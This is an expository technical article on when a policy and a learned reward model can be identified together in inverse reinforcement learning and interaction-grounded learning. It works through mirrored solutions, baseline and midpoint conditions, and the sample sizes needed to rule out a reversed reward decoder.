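# Identifiability when a policy and a reward model are learned together

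## Policies, rewards and three questions about recovering them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. After each choice it receives a number, the reward, and it learns to act so as to maximize the total reward. Many problems don't come with such a number. An experienced driver can show how to join a busy motorway but would struggle to write a formula that scores every way of doing it. A person gesturing at a robot gives it a reaction to interpret but no score. Methods for these problems learn both a policy, which is the rule by which the program acts, and a reward model, which is a function that scores actions, outcomes or feedback in place of the unknown true reward.

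The learner evaluates its policy with its reward model. If the reward model ranks bad outcomes above good ones, a harmful policy can score highly. Identifiability is the question of whether the data, under stated assumptions, rule out such a pair of policy and reward model.

### Decisions, rewards and value

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define by five components. The first two are a set of states S and a set of actions A. A transition function T gives the probability T(s′|s, a) that the system moves to state s′ after the agent takes action a in state s. A reward function R assigns a number to each state, or to each action in a state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state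 and action.

Arora and Doshi's running example is a car merging into a congested freeway. The states describe the cars' positions and speeds, and the actions include braking, slowing and accelerating gently. They first suggest a reward of +1 for an action that reduces the speed difference between two cars near the merging point and −1 for one that increases it. This reward leaves out other parts of a good merge, such as keeping a safe distance from the cars in front and behind. Balancing these parts by hand takes a lot of trial and error, which is the practical reason to learn the reward instead.

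A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. Its value V(π) is the true reward it can expect to collect, with later rewards discounted:

V(π) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …]

Here E is the average over everything random, and the subscripts count time steps. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps from now counts for about 0.35 of the same reward now. A policy is optimal, written π\*, if no other policy has a higher value.

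Some problems have no future to plan for. A doctor reads a patient's record, picks a treatment and sees how it turns out, and the choice has no bearing on who walks in next. Treatment choice is the example that Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, use for the contextual bandit, the one-step case of the Markov decision process. The state goes by the name of context and the letter x. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, puts the difference this way: the action affects the reward but has no effect on the external environment. Discounting drops out, and the value becomes a plain average,

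V(π) = E[R(x, a)],

over contexts drawn from a fixed distribution and actions drawn from the policy. If the reward is always 0 or 1, V(π) is simply the share of rounds that go well. A policy that succeeds with 70 patients in 100 has a value of 0.7.

### Demonstrations, and feedback of unknown meaning

Two kinds of data can take the place of observed rewards. One is a record of someone doing the task well. In 1998 Stuart Russell posed the problem of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour, and Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, derived three algorithms for the case where that behaviour is optimal. The problem is called inverse reinforcement learning because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and produces behaviour. The observed party is usually called the expert and the program the learner. In a well-known application that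 Arora and Doshi describe, researchers recorded an expert helicopter pilot, inferred how the pilot weighed 24 features of the flight, and used the resulting reward to train a remote-controlled helicopter in advanced manoeuvres.

Economists have worked on the same problem for decades. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives the examples of workers choosing between job offers, shoppers redeeming coupons and physicians deciding on treatments. In each case the analyst has a fixed log of states, actions and next states (s, a, s′), but no rewards.

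The other kind of data comes from the learner's own attempts. *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) considers a learner that acts and gets a reaction but does not know what the reaction means. The learner might be a robot whose user has personal hand gestures, a smart speaker whose user shows annoyance in an unusual way, or a computer that receives electrical signals from the brain. Current brain-computer interfaces usually avoid the problem by training on labelled recordings. This is laborious, and the interfaces may need retraining as sensors shift. Some people cannot supply the labels at all, such as conscious patients who are unable to move or speak.

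Each round of interaction-grounded learning runs as follows. The environment draws a context x and shows it to the learner. The learner chooses an action a from a finite list of K actions. The environment then generates a reward r, either 0 or 1, which stays hidden, and a feedback signal y, which the learner sees. An ordinary contextual bandit learner would have seen r itself. This one has to fit a reward decoder ψ, a reward model that reads y and outputs a guess between 0 and 1 at the hidden reward. Averaging the decoder's output over the rounds that a policy would produce gives a decoded value,

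V(π, ψ) = E[ψ(y)],

which the learner can estimate, unlike V(π), which it cannot.

Xie and colleagues distinguish their setting from inverse reinforcement learning because their learner has no expert demonstrations and fits the decoder and policy jointly from interaction. This makes the data different, but the fitting has more in common, because many inverse methods also adjust a reward and a policy together. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, one of the methods Kang analyses, trains a classifier to tell the expert's transitions from those of the current policy. It alternates this with training the policy to produce transitions that the classifier labels as the expert's. The reward model is part of the classifier, so it changes as the policy does.

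Both settings therefore have a joint objective, which is either a single score or a linked pair of problems that the learner optimises over the policy and reward model together. The intended solution pairs the best policy with a reward model that points in the same direction as the true reward. The mirrored solution pairs a reversed reward model with the policy that is best under it, which performs badly under the true reward.

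The main difference between the two settings is how the learner can tell high reward from low. With demonstrations, the learner presumes that the expert is doing well, and this outside knowledge fixes the direction of the reward. Interaction with unexplained feedback provides no such presumption, so another assumption has to fix the direction. Xie and colleagues assume that actions chosen at random usually fail.

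### What counts as recovering a reward

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it under the stated assumptions. You can show that a quantity is not identifiable by finding two candidates that produce the same data. Kang applies this to rewards: if two reward functions lead to the same expert policy, the logs have the same distribution under both, and no estimator that uses only those logs can distinguish them, however large the sample.

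In Kang's comparison of the two research traditions, economists explain the randomness in people's choices by private shocks to how much they like each option, while machine learning researchers add a bonus for spreading choices over several actions. Under matching normalisations, the two accounts predict exactly the same behaviour, so it is impossible to tell from a log of choices which is right, though for most purposes this doesn't matter.

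Demanding the exact true reward would be hopeless and mostly pointless. Doubling every reward, or adding 5 to each, leaves the best policy unchanged in an ongoing decision process, so these changes are harmless if the learner only wants to act well in the same environment. Multiplying every reward by −1, however, turns the best policy into the worst. "Identifiable" will therefore mean determined exactly or up to a named set of harmless changes, which must be chosen with care. The set of rewards that fit an expert's behaviour can be very large, and it always includes a reward of zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal under that reward.

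Arora and Doshi reject scoring an attempt at recovery by comparing reward functions directly, for the reason just given. They also criticise counting the states in which the learned policy differs from the expert's, since one wrong action in a critical state can ruin the task. They favour measuring the difference in value between the two policies, with both values computed under the true reward. This error is zero whenever the learned policy is as good as the expert's, even if it acts differently. Abbeel and Ng (2004) had already built a method around this idea in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method can produce a policy that performs about as well as the expert without ever finding the expert's actual reward.

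### Two buttons

Suppose a learner can press one of two buttons, left or right, and its user wants it to press left. The hidden reward is 1 for left and 0 for right. The user hums when the learner presses left and taps the table when it presses right. The learner is told that these sounds reflect her satisfaction, but not which sound means she is satisfied.

The learner can decode a hum as 1 and a tap as 0, which makes pressing left the best policy. It can also decode them the other way round, which makes pressing right the best policy. Each policy has a decoded value of 1 under its own decoder, but the true value is 1 for pressing left and 0 for pressing right. More presses would not help the learner choose between the decoders, because each button would keep producing the same sound and both decoders would fit the data equally well.

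The learner can also score 1 by decoding every sound as satisfaction. Counting only a policy's gain over random pressing rules this out, because the gain under that decoder is 0. The other two pairs each gain 1 − ½ = ½, so they remain tied, and breaking the tie requires outside information.

One way to learn which button the user prefers would be to watch her press them herself. If she presses left a hundred times in a row, and the learner assumes that she knows what she wants and chooses it, then left must be worth at least as much to her as right, though the learner can't tell how much more. Without that assumption, she could instead prefer right, because a person who reliably picks the option she likes less would leave the same record.

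### Three separate questions

Claims that a method "recovers the reward" conflate at least three issues, and a method can succeed on one and fail on another.

The first question is whether, with unlimited data, the intended solution is the unique global optimum of the joint objective. Every average over the sample is then replaced by its exact expected value, and the intended solution must score strictly higher than every other pair of policy and reward model, apart from harmless variants. With two buttons, it does not. If the machine instead has ten buttons, only one of which makes the user hum, and the learner is built to assume that random presses usually disappoint her, only one reading of the sounds fits that assumption, because hums are rare and taps are common. The answer depends on the problem, the assumptions and the objective, not on computing power. A badly designed objective can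 have a unique optimum that is the wrong pair, so it is also necessary to check which pair scores highest.

Real learners have finite samples, so they can mistake disapproval for approval. Suppose the learner presses buttons at random on the ten-button machine and takes the less frequent sound for approval. After three presses, there is nearly a 3 per cent chance that hums outnumber taps and the learner gets the meaning backwards. After five presses, the chance is under 1 per cent. A small sample usually makes an estimate somewhat inaccurate, but here it can reverse the estimate's sign and produce a policy that seeks out displeasure. Xie and colleagues therefore make their guarantee conditional on having enough data to exclude a reversed decoder with high probability. The guarantee requires more data when the learner can choose from a richer collection of policies and decoders, because a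 wrong pair is then more likely to fit by chance.

Even when the sample is large enough for the intended solution to score highest, training may not find it. Training normally makes small adjustments that each raise the score a little, so it can stop at a local optimum, which is a pair that no small adjustment improves even though a better pair exists. If the ten-button learner starts out slightly inclined to treat taps as approval, its policy drifts towards buttons that produce taps. The score then rises further if the decoder leans harder towards taps, so the policy and decoder reinforce each other until they settle on the mirrored solution. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, training could easily converge to the reversed pair, and they had to add restarts and a correction to the decoder to get it out.

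## Two competing optima when the reward is decoded from feedback

No training procedure will recover the intended pair if the mirrored pair has the higher score. Xie and colleagues studied this problem for interaction-grounded learning with unlimited data. Under one assumption about the feedback, their objective is the product of two numbers, one set by the policy and one by the decoder. The product is positive when both numbers have the same sign, and the mirrored pair makes both negative.

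### What the feedback may depend on

Learning a reward from feedback requires some assumption about how the two are related. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* (Xie, Saran and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple case where learning is impossible. Suppose the feedback only repeats the context and the action, and the reward is a fixed function of those two. Anyone who knew the function could compute the reward exactly from the feedback. But the learner already has the context and the action, so the feedback adds no information. For any environment where a method succeeds, there is another that produces the same data where it fails.

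The 2021 theory assumes conditional independence: given the reward, the feedback has the same distribution whatever the context and the action were. In symbols,

P(y | x, a, r) = P(y | r).

For the user with the two buttons, this means that her hum expresses only satisfaction and sounds the same whichever button pleased her. This is a strong assumption. In a recommender system, it would mean that all users express their preferences identically for all content, as Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues (2022) point out in *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)*. They cite evidence against this, including a finding that older users click on recommendations more than three times as often as younger ones. Feedback that reveals the action also breaks the assumption and requires a different method.

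### From decoded value to a product

If feedback depends only on the reward, two averages are enough to describe how a decoder ψ behaves:

m₁ = E[ψ(y) | r = 1]  and  m₀ = E[ψ(y) | r = 0].

The decoder gap is their difference, Δψ = m₁ − m₀. A perfect decoder has a gap of 1, a decoder that ignores the feedback has a gap of 0, and a perfectly reversed one has a gap of −1. Noise in the feedback limits the gap. If the user hums 75 per cent of the time when she is pleased and 25 per cent of the time when she is not, then reading a hum as 1 and a tap as 0 gives a gap of 0.5, and no other reading of the two sounds gives a larger one. Replacing any decoder ψ by its reversal 1 − ψ changes the sign of the gap but not its size.

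The decoded value of a policy can now be worked out in four lines.

V(π, ψ) = E[ψ(y)]

= P(r = 1)·E[ψ(y) | r = 1] + P(r = 0)·E[ψ(y) | r = 0]

= V(π)·m₁ + (1 − V(π))·m₀

= m₀ + V(π)·Δψ

The second line splits the rounds by their hidden reward. The third line replaces P(r = 1) with V(π), because the reward is always 0 or 1. By conditional independence, the feedback given a reward doesn't depend on how the policy obtained that reward, so m₁ and m₀ are the same for every policy. The last line collects the terms in V(π).

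As with the two buttons, the learner cannot simply maximise this decoded value, because a decoder that always outputs 1 scores 1 under any policy (m₀ = 1 and Δψ = 0). A perfect decoder paired with the best policy scores only V(π\*). If the best policy succeeds in 90 per cent of rounds, this intended pair scores 0.9, less than the decoder that ignores the feedback.

The trouble lies in the term m₀, the credit that the decoder gives to failures. Xie and colleagues remove it by subtracting the decoded value of a baseline policy π_bad, one known in advance to do badly:

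J(π, ψ) = V(π, ψ) − V(π_bad, ψ)

= [m₀ + V(π)·Δψ] − [m₀ + V(π_bad)·Δψ]

= (V(π) − V(π_bad))·Δψ

Any decoder that ignores the feedback now scores 0. With a decoder gap of 0.5, a policy that succeeds 90 per cent of the time scores 0.4 against a baseline that succeeds 10 per cent.

The algebra works with any policy in place of π_bad, because m₀ still cancels. Whether the baseline is bad matters only when the learner has to distinguish the two directions of the reward.

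### The other way to a positive product

In the intended solution, both factors of J are positive because the policy beats the baseline and the decoder gives successes a higher average output than failures. Both factors are negative in the mirrored solution, where the policy does worse than the baseline and the decoder gives failures the higher average output. In a perfectly decodable problem where the best policy succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the baseline 30 per cent and the worst policy never, the intended pair scores (0.8 − 0.3)·1 = 0.5 and the mirrored pair scores (0 − 0.3)·(−1) = 0.3. Reversing only one factor makes the score negative, so the objective has two separate peaks.

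The intended peak is higher in this example because of the numbers chosen. As with the two buttons, feedback alone cannot identify the intended peak, because an environment with every reward and the meaning of every sound reversed would produce the same data. The baseline's success rate does differ, at 30 per cent in the original environment and 70 per cent in the reversed one. The learner can rule out the reversed environment only if it has prior information that the baseline does badly. This outside information is the anchor that fixes the direction of the reward.

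Later papers on this setting all need an assumption that breaks the symmetry between a reward of 1 and a reward of 0. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward*, say that learning is impossible without one. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback*, say the same of interactions that run over several steps before any feedback arrives.

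The symmetry remains under a different training objective. Hu, Farnia and Leung (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning*, train the decoder with mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. They look for a decoded reward that accounts for whatever the feedback reveals about context and action, and they add a term that favours decoded rewards related to context and action. The method is meant to cope better with noisy feedback, and it outperformed the original method in their experiments. But swapping the labels 0 and 1 does not change mutual information, so a decoder and its reversal get exactly the same score under this objective, and the choice between them has to be made on other grounds.

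### How bad the baseline has to be

Xie and colleagues state their identifiability assumption as an inequality:

(V(π\*) − V(π_bad))·Δψ\* ≥ V(π_bad) + η, with η > 0.

Here π\* is the best policy available to the learner and ψ\* is the decoder with the largest gap. The left-hand side is the score of the intended pair. The right-hand side is an upper bound on the score of any mirrored pair, plus the identifiability margin η.

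The bound takes only a few steps to prove. A pair whose two factors are both negative scores

(V(π_bad) − V(π))·|Δψ|.

No policy has a value below 0, so the factor in brackets is at most V(π_bad). The decoder's outputs lie between 0 and 1, so |Δψ| is at most 1. The product is therefore at most V(π_bad), and it reaches this bound when the policy always fails and the decoder is perfectly reversed. Pairs whose factors have opposite signs score below 0, and pairs with a zero factor score 0. When both factors are positive, the score is at most the largest policy advantage multiplied by the largest gap. So under the assumption, the intended pair has the highest score, at least η above every mirrored pair. Another pair can reach the same score only if its policy matches π\* in value and its decoder matches ψ\* in gap.

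With unlimited data, any positive margin η is enough. The size of η matters with finite samples, because errors in the estimated scores can cancel a small margin.

The most common baseline is uniformly random choice. Suppose there are K actions and exactly one is right in each context, as in naming a handwritten digit. Random choice then succeeds with probability 1/K. If some available policy is always right, another is always wrong, and the decoder can be perfect, the intended pair scores 1 − 1/K and the mirrored pair scores 1/K.

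| Actions | Value of random choice | Intended pair | Mirrored pair | Largest margin η | Decoder gap needed for the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | above 1/9 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | above 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | none is enough |

The last column shows how much noise there can be before the assumption fails. With an imperfect decoder, the intended pair scores (1 − 1/K)·Δψ\*, which exceeds 1/K only if Δψ\* is greater than 1/(K − 1). If a user hums 60 per cent of the time when pleased and 40 per cent of the time when not, Δψ\* is at most 0.2, which is enough with ten actions but not with three. Hu and colleagues raise this difficulty for brain-computer interfaces, where noise can make it hard to tell the signals that follow success from those that follow failure.

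With two actions and a random baseline, the tie does not depend on one action being right and the other wrong. For any policy π, let π′ be the policy that picks each action exactly as often as π picks the other one. Together the two policies give each action a total probability of 1 in every context, which is twice what a coin flip gives it. Hence

V(π) + V(π′) = 2V(π_bad),

and if π beats the baseline by some amount, π′ falls short of it by the same amount. The pair (π′, 1 − ψ) then has exactly the score of (π, ψ). This holds even when rewards are rare. If one button works 30 per cent of the time and the other never works, random pressing fails in 85 per cent of rounds, and yet the intended pair and the mirrored pair both score 0.15 with a perfect decoder.

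So the learner needs a different baseline or a different method. For example, a two-action problem might come with an existing policy known to be right only 20 per cent of the time. If a perfect policy and decoder are available, the intended pair then scores 0.8 and the mirrored pair scores at most 0.2.

### The midpoint condition

The published inequality allows for the highest score that a mirrored pair could have in any problem. That score may be lower in a particular problem, so the derivation below, which is ours and not Xie and colleagues', gives the exact condition under which the intended pair scores higher.

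Let the learner's collection of decoders contain the reversal of each of its members. This is easy to arrange: as Xie and colleagues note in their 2022 paper, adding all the reversals only doubles the collection. Write D for the largest decoder gap, and assume that it is above 0. The most negative gap is then −D. Write π_worst for the worst policy available. The best intended pair and the best mirrored pair score

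D·(V(π\*) − V(π_bad))  and  D·(V(π_bad) − V(π_worst)).

D is a common factor, so it has no effect on which score is higher. The intended pair wins if and only if

V(π_bad) < ½·(V(π\*) + V(π_worst)).

The baseline's value, V(π_bad), must lie below the midpoint of the best and worst values. The lead is D·(V(π\*) + V(π_worst) − 2V(π_bad)), so the decoder's quality affects its size but not its sign.

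A baseline that fails most of the time can still succeed too often for the intended pair to score highest. Suppose three buttons work with probabilities 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and each sound has a single meaning, so that a perfect decoder exists. Random pressing succeeds one time in three, slightly above 0.3, the midpoint of the best and worst values. The intended pair therefore scores 0.6 − 0.333, or about 0.267, while the mirrored pair scores 0.333. A learner that optimised J perfectly would read taps as approval and press the one button that never works, and more data would only reinforce this answer.

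In other problems, the published assumption fails even though the intended pair still scores highest. Suppose one of three actions is right in each context, the best policy has value 1 and the worst has value 0, and the user is the noisy one from before, whose sounds allow a gap of at most 0.5. The intended pair scores (1 − 1/3)·0.5 = 1/3. This equals V(π_bad), so the inequality fails for any positive η. But the noise also lowers the mirrored pair's score to (1/3)·0.5 = 1/6, which is half the intended pair's score. The assumption is therefore sufficient for identifiability but not necessary.

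The published version does have an advantage, which is that it needs no knowledge of the worst policy and no symmetry in the collection of decoders. If a collection happened to contain a perfectly reversed decoder but, pointing the right way, only one with a gap of 0.5, the two pairs in the three-action problem would tie at 1/3. In general, with D₊ for the largest positive gap and D₋ for the size of the most negative one, the intended pair wins when

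D₊·(V(π\*) − V(π_bad)) > D₋·(V(π_bad) − V(π_worst)).

Setting D₋ to 1 and V(π_worst) to 0 gives back the inequality of Xie and colleagues, without the margin.

The range of available policies also matters, because a reversed decoder can earn a positive score only if the collection holds a policy worse than the baseline. A comparable case is the calibration-free interface in *The Open Vault Challenge* (Grizou, 2019), a vault that a user opens with a four-digit code without entering the digits directly. The screen colours some digits yellow and others grey, and the user presses the button for the colour of the digit she has in mind. In the harder version, the buttons have no colours and the program is not told what each one means. For each candidate digit, the program labels the presses as though the user had that digit in mind, and it keeps the digit that makes the labels most consistent.

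A mirrored reading of the buttons would need a digit that always had the opposite colour to the true one. If the colouring varies enough from round to round, no digit does, and the program can work out both the code and the meaning of the buttons without any bad baseline. If there were only two digits, always in opposite colours, the program would again be unable to tell the two readings apart.

### Methods that also use how rare success is

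The objective J fails on the three buttons with success rates of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, but a learner could still succeed if it knows that random pressing usually fails and that each sound has a single meaning. It could then interpret the rarer sound, the hum, as approval, as on the ten-button machine. J doesn't use this rarity because it subtracts one policy's decoded value from another's, which cancels their overall level. Requiring the decoder to give the baseline an average below one half would exclude the reversed decoder, which gives it two thirds.

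Maghakian and colleagues take a route that uses the rarity of reward directly. They allow different users to express satisfaction in different ways, but assume that each user reacts in the same way to all the content she likes. Their method trains a model to guess, from the context and the feedback, which action the learner took. They also assume that, for each user, more than half of randomly chosen items earn a reward of 0. If the reward was 0, Bayes' rule gives

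P(a | y, x) = P(r = 0 | a, x)·P(a | x) / P(r = 0 | x) ≤ 2P(a | x),

because the numerator is at most P(a | x) and the denominator is above one half. Feedback that more than doubles the probability of the action taken can therefore not have come from a reward of 0. With ten items shown at random, each starts at 10 per cent, and a reaction that lifts the displayed item above 20 per cent must signal something other than indifference.

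Zhang and colleagues (2024) refine this rule and prove when it leads to the best policy. In every context, the expected rewards of the K actions must add up to at most a known number α, which is below K/2. The best action must have an expected reward of at least θ, where θ is greater than α/(K − α). The learner then counts a round as a success only if the feedback gives the chosen action a probability of at least θ/α. They show that the resulting reward estimate never exceeds the true reward and equals it whenever the chosen action was the best one.

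For the three buttons, α is 1 and θ is 0.6, which exceeds the required 0.5. After a hum, the probabilities that the first, second or third button caused it are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. After a tap, they are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Only a hum after the first button reaches the threshold of 0.6, so the learner assigns the first button a value of 0.6 and the others 0, and chooses correctly. The rule works because failures are spread over most of the buttons, which makes the button harder to infer from a disapproving sound than from an approving one.

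This condition is easier to meet than the midpoint condition in one respect. If v is the value of random choice and the worst action is worth nothing, the midpoint condition requires a best value above 2v. When α equals the actual sum of the expected rewards, the condition of Zhang and colleagues requires a best value above v/(1 − v), which is smaller whenever v is below one half. It covers the two buttons of which one works 30 per cent of the time and the other never works, where J always produces a tie. However, it must hold in every context, not just on average, and the learner must know α and θ. Some decoder must also recover the reward from context and feedback without error, so the theorem doesn't cover a user who sometimes hums by mistake.

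A learner can safely treat rare feedback as a sign of success only if other outcomes don't also produce it. Maghakian and colleagues tested a learner that recognised only two states, satisfied and not satisfied, on data from a commercial image recommender. It sometimes maximised feedback that was plainly negative. People ignore most of what a website shows them, so anger is about as hard to provoke as delight, and both depend strongly on the item. The learner therefore treated the two alike. To separate them, the researchers had to add a third state for dissatisfaction and a hand-specified function that flags some signals as definitely negative.

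Comparing actions also doesn't help when all actions are equally good. In the multi-step setting of the 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues, an interaction can reach a final state in which every action has the same expected reward c. The feedback then has the same distribution whatever the learner does, and that distribution does not reveal c. The learner still needs c to decide whether the state is worth reaching, so Zhang and colleagues assume that the designer provides it. In their example, a conversational agent is stuck on a generic "I don't know", and a designer might assign that state a reward of 0.

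### Why clustering the feedback is not enough

Xie and colleagues proved that a simpler method, which ignores the actions at first, cannot work in general. In this method, the learner collects a large amount of feedback, sorts it into two groups by similarity, and then decides which group means success. The proof uses ten environments based on digits, all of which produce the same distribution of feedback.

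One such family has ten environments, one for each digit. Each environment has ten actions, one of them right in each context, and the feedback is an image of a digit. In environment 7, a success yields an image of a 7, and a failure yields an image of one of the other nine digits, each equally likely. The other environments work the same way with their own digits. Under random actions, success occurs a tenth of the time, so a tenth of the images in environment 7 are 7s, and the rest are split equally among the other nine digits. Every digit therefore makes up a tenth of the images in every environment. An algorithm may sort the images perfectly by digit and still be unable to determine which digit signals success.

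A method that uses only the pictures receives the same data in all ten environments, so it must treat them alike. Suppose it takes 3 as the sign of success. In environment 7, successes never produce a 3 and failures produce one a ninth of the time, so the decoder gap is 0 − 1/9 = −1/9. The best policy under this decoder always fails, which gives it a true value of 0, compared with 0.1 for choosing at random. The guess is wrong in nine of the ten environments, and in each of those the learner gets a mirrored solution.

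The joint objective separates the ten environments because it also uses the actions, and so depends on how the feedback changes when the learner acts differently. In environment 7, a policy that always picks the right action raises the share of 7s from 10% to 100%. With a decoder that recognises 7s, this policy scores 0.9. The decoder that recognises 3s scores at most (0.1 − 0)·(1/9), or about 0.011. Maghakian and colleagues observe that in their setting, the hidden reward is the only link between the action and the feedback once the context is known, so the feedback can help predict the action only through the reward.

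A related result holds for classifiers trained without labels. In *On the Minimal Supervision for Training Any Binary Classifier*, Lu, Niu and colleagues (2018) proved that a single unlabelled data set does not allow an unbiased estimate of the expected loss of an arbitrary binary classifier, but two unlabelled sets with different class proportions do. *Making Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets Almost Free of Supervision* (2023) proposes a method for when those proportions are unknown. It requires knowing only which data set in one pair has the larger share of positives.

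In interaction-grounded learning, the feedback gathered under π and under π_bad forms two such unlabelled sets. Conditional independence ensures that successes look the same in both sets, as do failures, so the sets differ only in their share of successes, V(π) and V(π_bad). The learner knows that π_bad does badly and has to search for a policy that does better, but it does not know in advance which set has the larger share. If it finds a policy that does worse than π_bad and the decoder counts that policy's failures as successes, the learner has ranked the two sets in the wrong order.

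## How much data it takes to rule out the mirrored solution

A learner with finite data can only estimate the scores of the intended and mirrored pairs. If the errors favor the mirrored pair by more than the intended pair's true lead, the learner picks the mirrored pair. Xie and colleagues worked out how many rounds of random exploration make this unlikely.

### How a sample can swap the scores

The learner estimates what a policy would earn from rounds in which it chose actions at random. Each round shows the result of only one of the K actions. Langford and Zhang, in *The Epoch-Greedy Algorithm for Contextual Multi-armed Bandits*, correct for this by counting a round K times if the policy would have chosen the same action, and not at all otherwise. A match happens once in K rounds on average, so the estimate is right on average. If random choice is also the baseline, a round with context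 x, action a and feedback y contributes

(K·π(a|x) − 1)·ψ(y)

to the estimate of J(π, ψ), and the learner averages these contributions.

Suppose a machine has three buttons and only the left one works. The user always hums after a success and taps after a failure. The intended pair has a true score of 2/3, and the best mirrored pair has 1/3. The learner makes six random presses: one left, three middle and two right. Under the intended pair, the left press contributes 2 and the taps contribute nothing, so the estimated score is 2/6, or 1/3. Under the mirrored pair that reads taps as approval and always presses the middle button, each middle press contributes 2 and each right press contributes −1. Its estimated score is 4/6, or 2/3, so the two estimates are the reverse of the true scores.

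After six random presses, a mirrored pair has a 56 per cent chance of outscoring the intended one. The chance falls to about 12 per cent after 60 presses and below 0.1 per cent after 300. In a problem this small, the learner could avoid the error by averaging each button's results separately, but it can't do that when every context is a new image that it sees only once.

### A threshold for direction, then a square-root rate

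Theorem 1 of Xie and colleagues turns this into a guarantee. Let π̂ and ψ̂ be the policy and decoder with the highest estimated score after n random rounds. Let ε be an error bound that holds for all available pairs at once: with probability at least 1 − δ, every estimated score lies within ε of the true J. The theorem assumes conditional independence and the identifiability margin η. If ε is at most η/2, then with high probability

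Δψ̂ > 0,

V(π\*) − V(π̂) ≤ 2ε/Δψ\*,

Δψ\* − Δψ̂ ≤ 2ε/(V(π\*) − V(π_bad)).

The first line means that the learned decoder is not mirrored. The second limits the policy's regret, which is the value it loses compared with the best policy. The third limits how far the decoder's gap falls short of the largest available gap.

The proof starts from the fact that the learner chose the pair with the highest estimate. That estimate is at least as high as the intended pair's, which is at most ε below the intended pair's true score. The chosen pair's own estimate may be up to ε too high. Hence

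J(π̂, ψ̂) ≥ J(π\*, ψ\*) − 2ε.

Every mirrored pair has a true score at least η below the intended pair's. If 2ε is less than η, the chosen pair cannot be mirrored, and if 2ε equals η, it can be mirrored only if there is an exact tie. Pairs with one positive and one negative factor score below zero, so the same inequality excludes them, and both factors of the chosen pair must be positive.

The two error bounds follow from the product form of J. The learned decoder's gap is at most Δψ\*, so putting Δψ\* in its place can only raise the left-hand side:

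(V(π̂) − V(π_bad))·Δψ\* ≥ (V(π\*) − V(π_bad))·Δψ\* − 2ε.

Dividing by Δψ\* gives the bound on regret. Putting V(π\*) in place of V(π̂) instead gives the bound on the decoder.

It remains to relate ε to the number of rounds. Each round's contribution lies between −1 and K − 1, a range of K. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average strays from its expected value when only the range is known, then gives

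ε = K·√(ι/(2n)).

Here ι depends logarithmically on N, the number of policy-decoder pairs the learner can choose from. It can be taken as ln(2N/δ), where δ is the chance of failure. With a million policies, a hundred thousand decoders and a 5 per cent chance of failure, ι ≈ 29.

Setting ε equal to η/2 gives the number of random rounds that guarantees the direction:

n = 2K²ι/η².

For K = 10 and ι = 29, this is about 9,100 rounds at a margin of 0.8 and 580,000 at a margin of 0.1, so a margin one-eighth as large requires 64 times as much data.

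With ten actions, only one of them right, a margin of 0.8 requires a perfect decoder and a perfect policy. If the user hums about 61 per cent of the time when pleased and 39 per cent when not, the largest decoder gap is only 0.22, so the margin falls to 0.1. The table compares this user with one who allows a perfect decoder, assuming that the best policy is always right.

| Random rounds | Error ε | Regret bound, clear feedback (η = 0.8) | Regret bound, noisy feedback (η = 0.1) |
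|---|---|---|---|
| 9,100 | 0.4 | 0.8 | no guarantee |
| 36,000 | 0.2 | 0.4 | no guarantee |
| 145,000 | 0.1 | 0.2 | no guarantee |
| 580,000 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.45 |

Below the threshold, the theorem cannot rule out a learner that has everything backwards and does worse than random choice. Once the data passes the threshold, the error shrinks at the usual square-root rate, so four times the data halves it. But crossing the threshold guarantees little more than that the learner has the direction right. At 9,100 rounds, the bound for the clear user still allows a policy that is right only 20 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for random choice.

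### Exploring before acting

An online learner is meant to earn reward while it learns. E2G, the online algorithm of Xie and colleagues, starts with a warm-up in which it acts only at random and records the feedback. It then alternates between exploring and exploiting. In each cycle, it adds random rounds to the record, refits the policy and decoder, and uses the fitted policy for a while.

The alternation follows Langford and Zhang's Epoch-Greedy algorithm for learners that observe the reward. Each epoch has one random round followed by a run of rounds with the best policy so far, and the runs get longer as the estimates improve. Only the random rounds go into the estimates, because the others over-represent the actions the policy already favours. Epoch-Greedy can exploit from the first epoch because a learner that observes rewards has no systematic bias towards failures. E2G could end up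 systematically choosing failures if it exploited that early, so it needs the warm-up.

Xie and colleagues' Theorem 2 bounds the total regret over T rounds by the length of the warm-up plus a term that grows as T^(2/3). The second term comes from the balance between exploring and exploiting. After n random rounds, each exploitation round costs at most 2ε/Δψ\*. If the learner exploits for about 1/ε rounds per epoch, an epoch costs at most about 1 + 2/Δψ\*, however long it is. Since 1/ε grows as √n, the first L epochs cover a number of rounds proportional to L^(3/2), and T rounds take a number of epochs proportional to T^(2/3). With this schedule, the whole bound is

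2K²ι/η² + O(K^(2/3)·ι^(1/3)·T^(2/3)/Δψ\*),

where O hides a constant factor. Regret per round therefore falls towards zero in a long run, but a small margin can make the first term dominate for a very long time.

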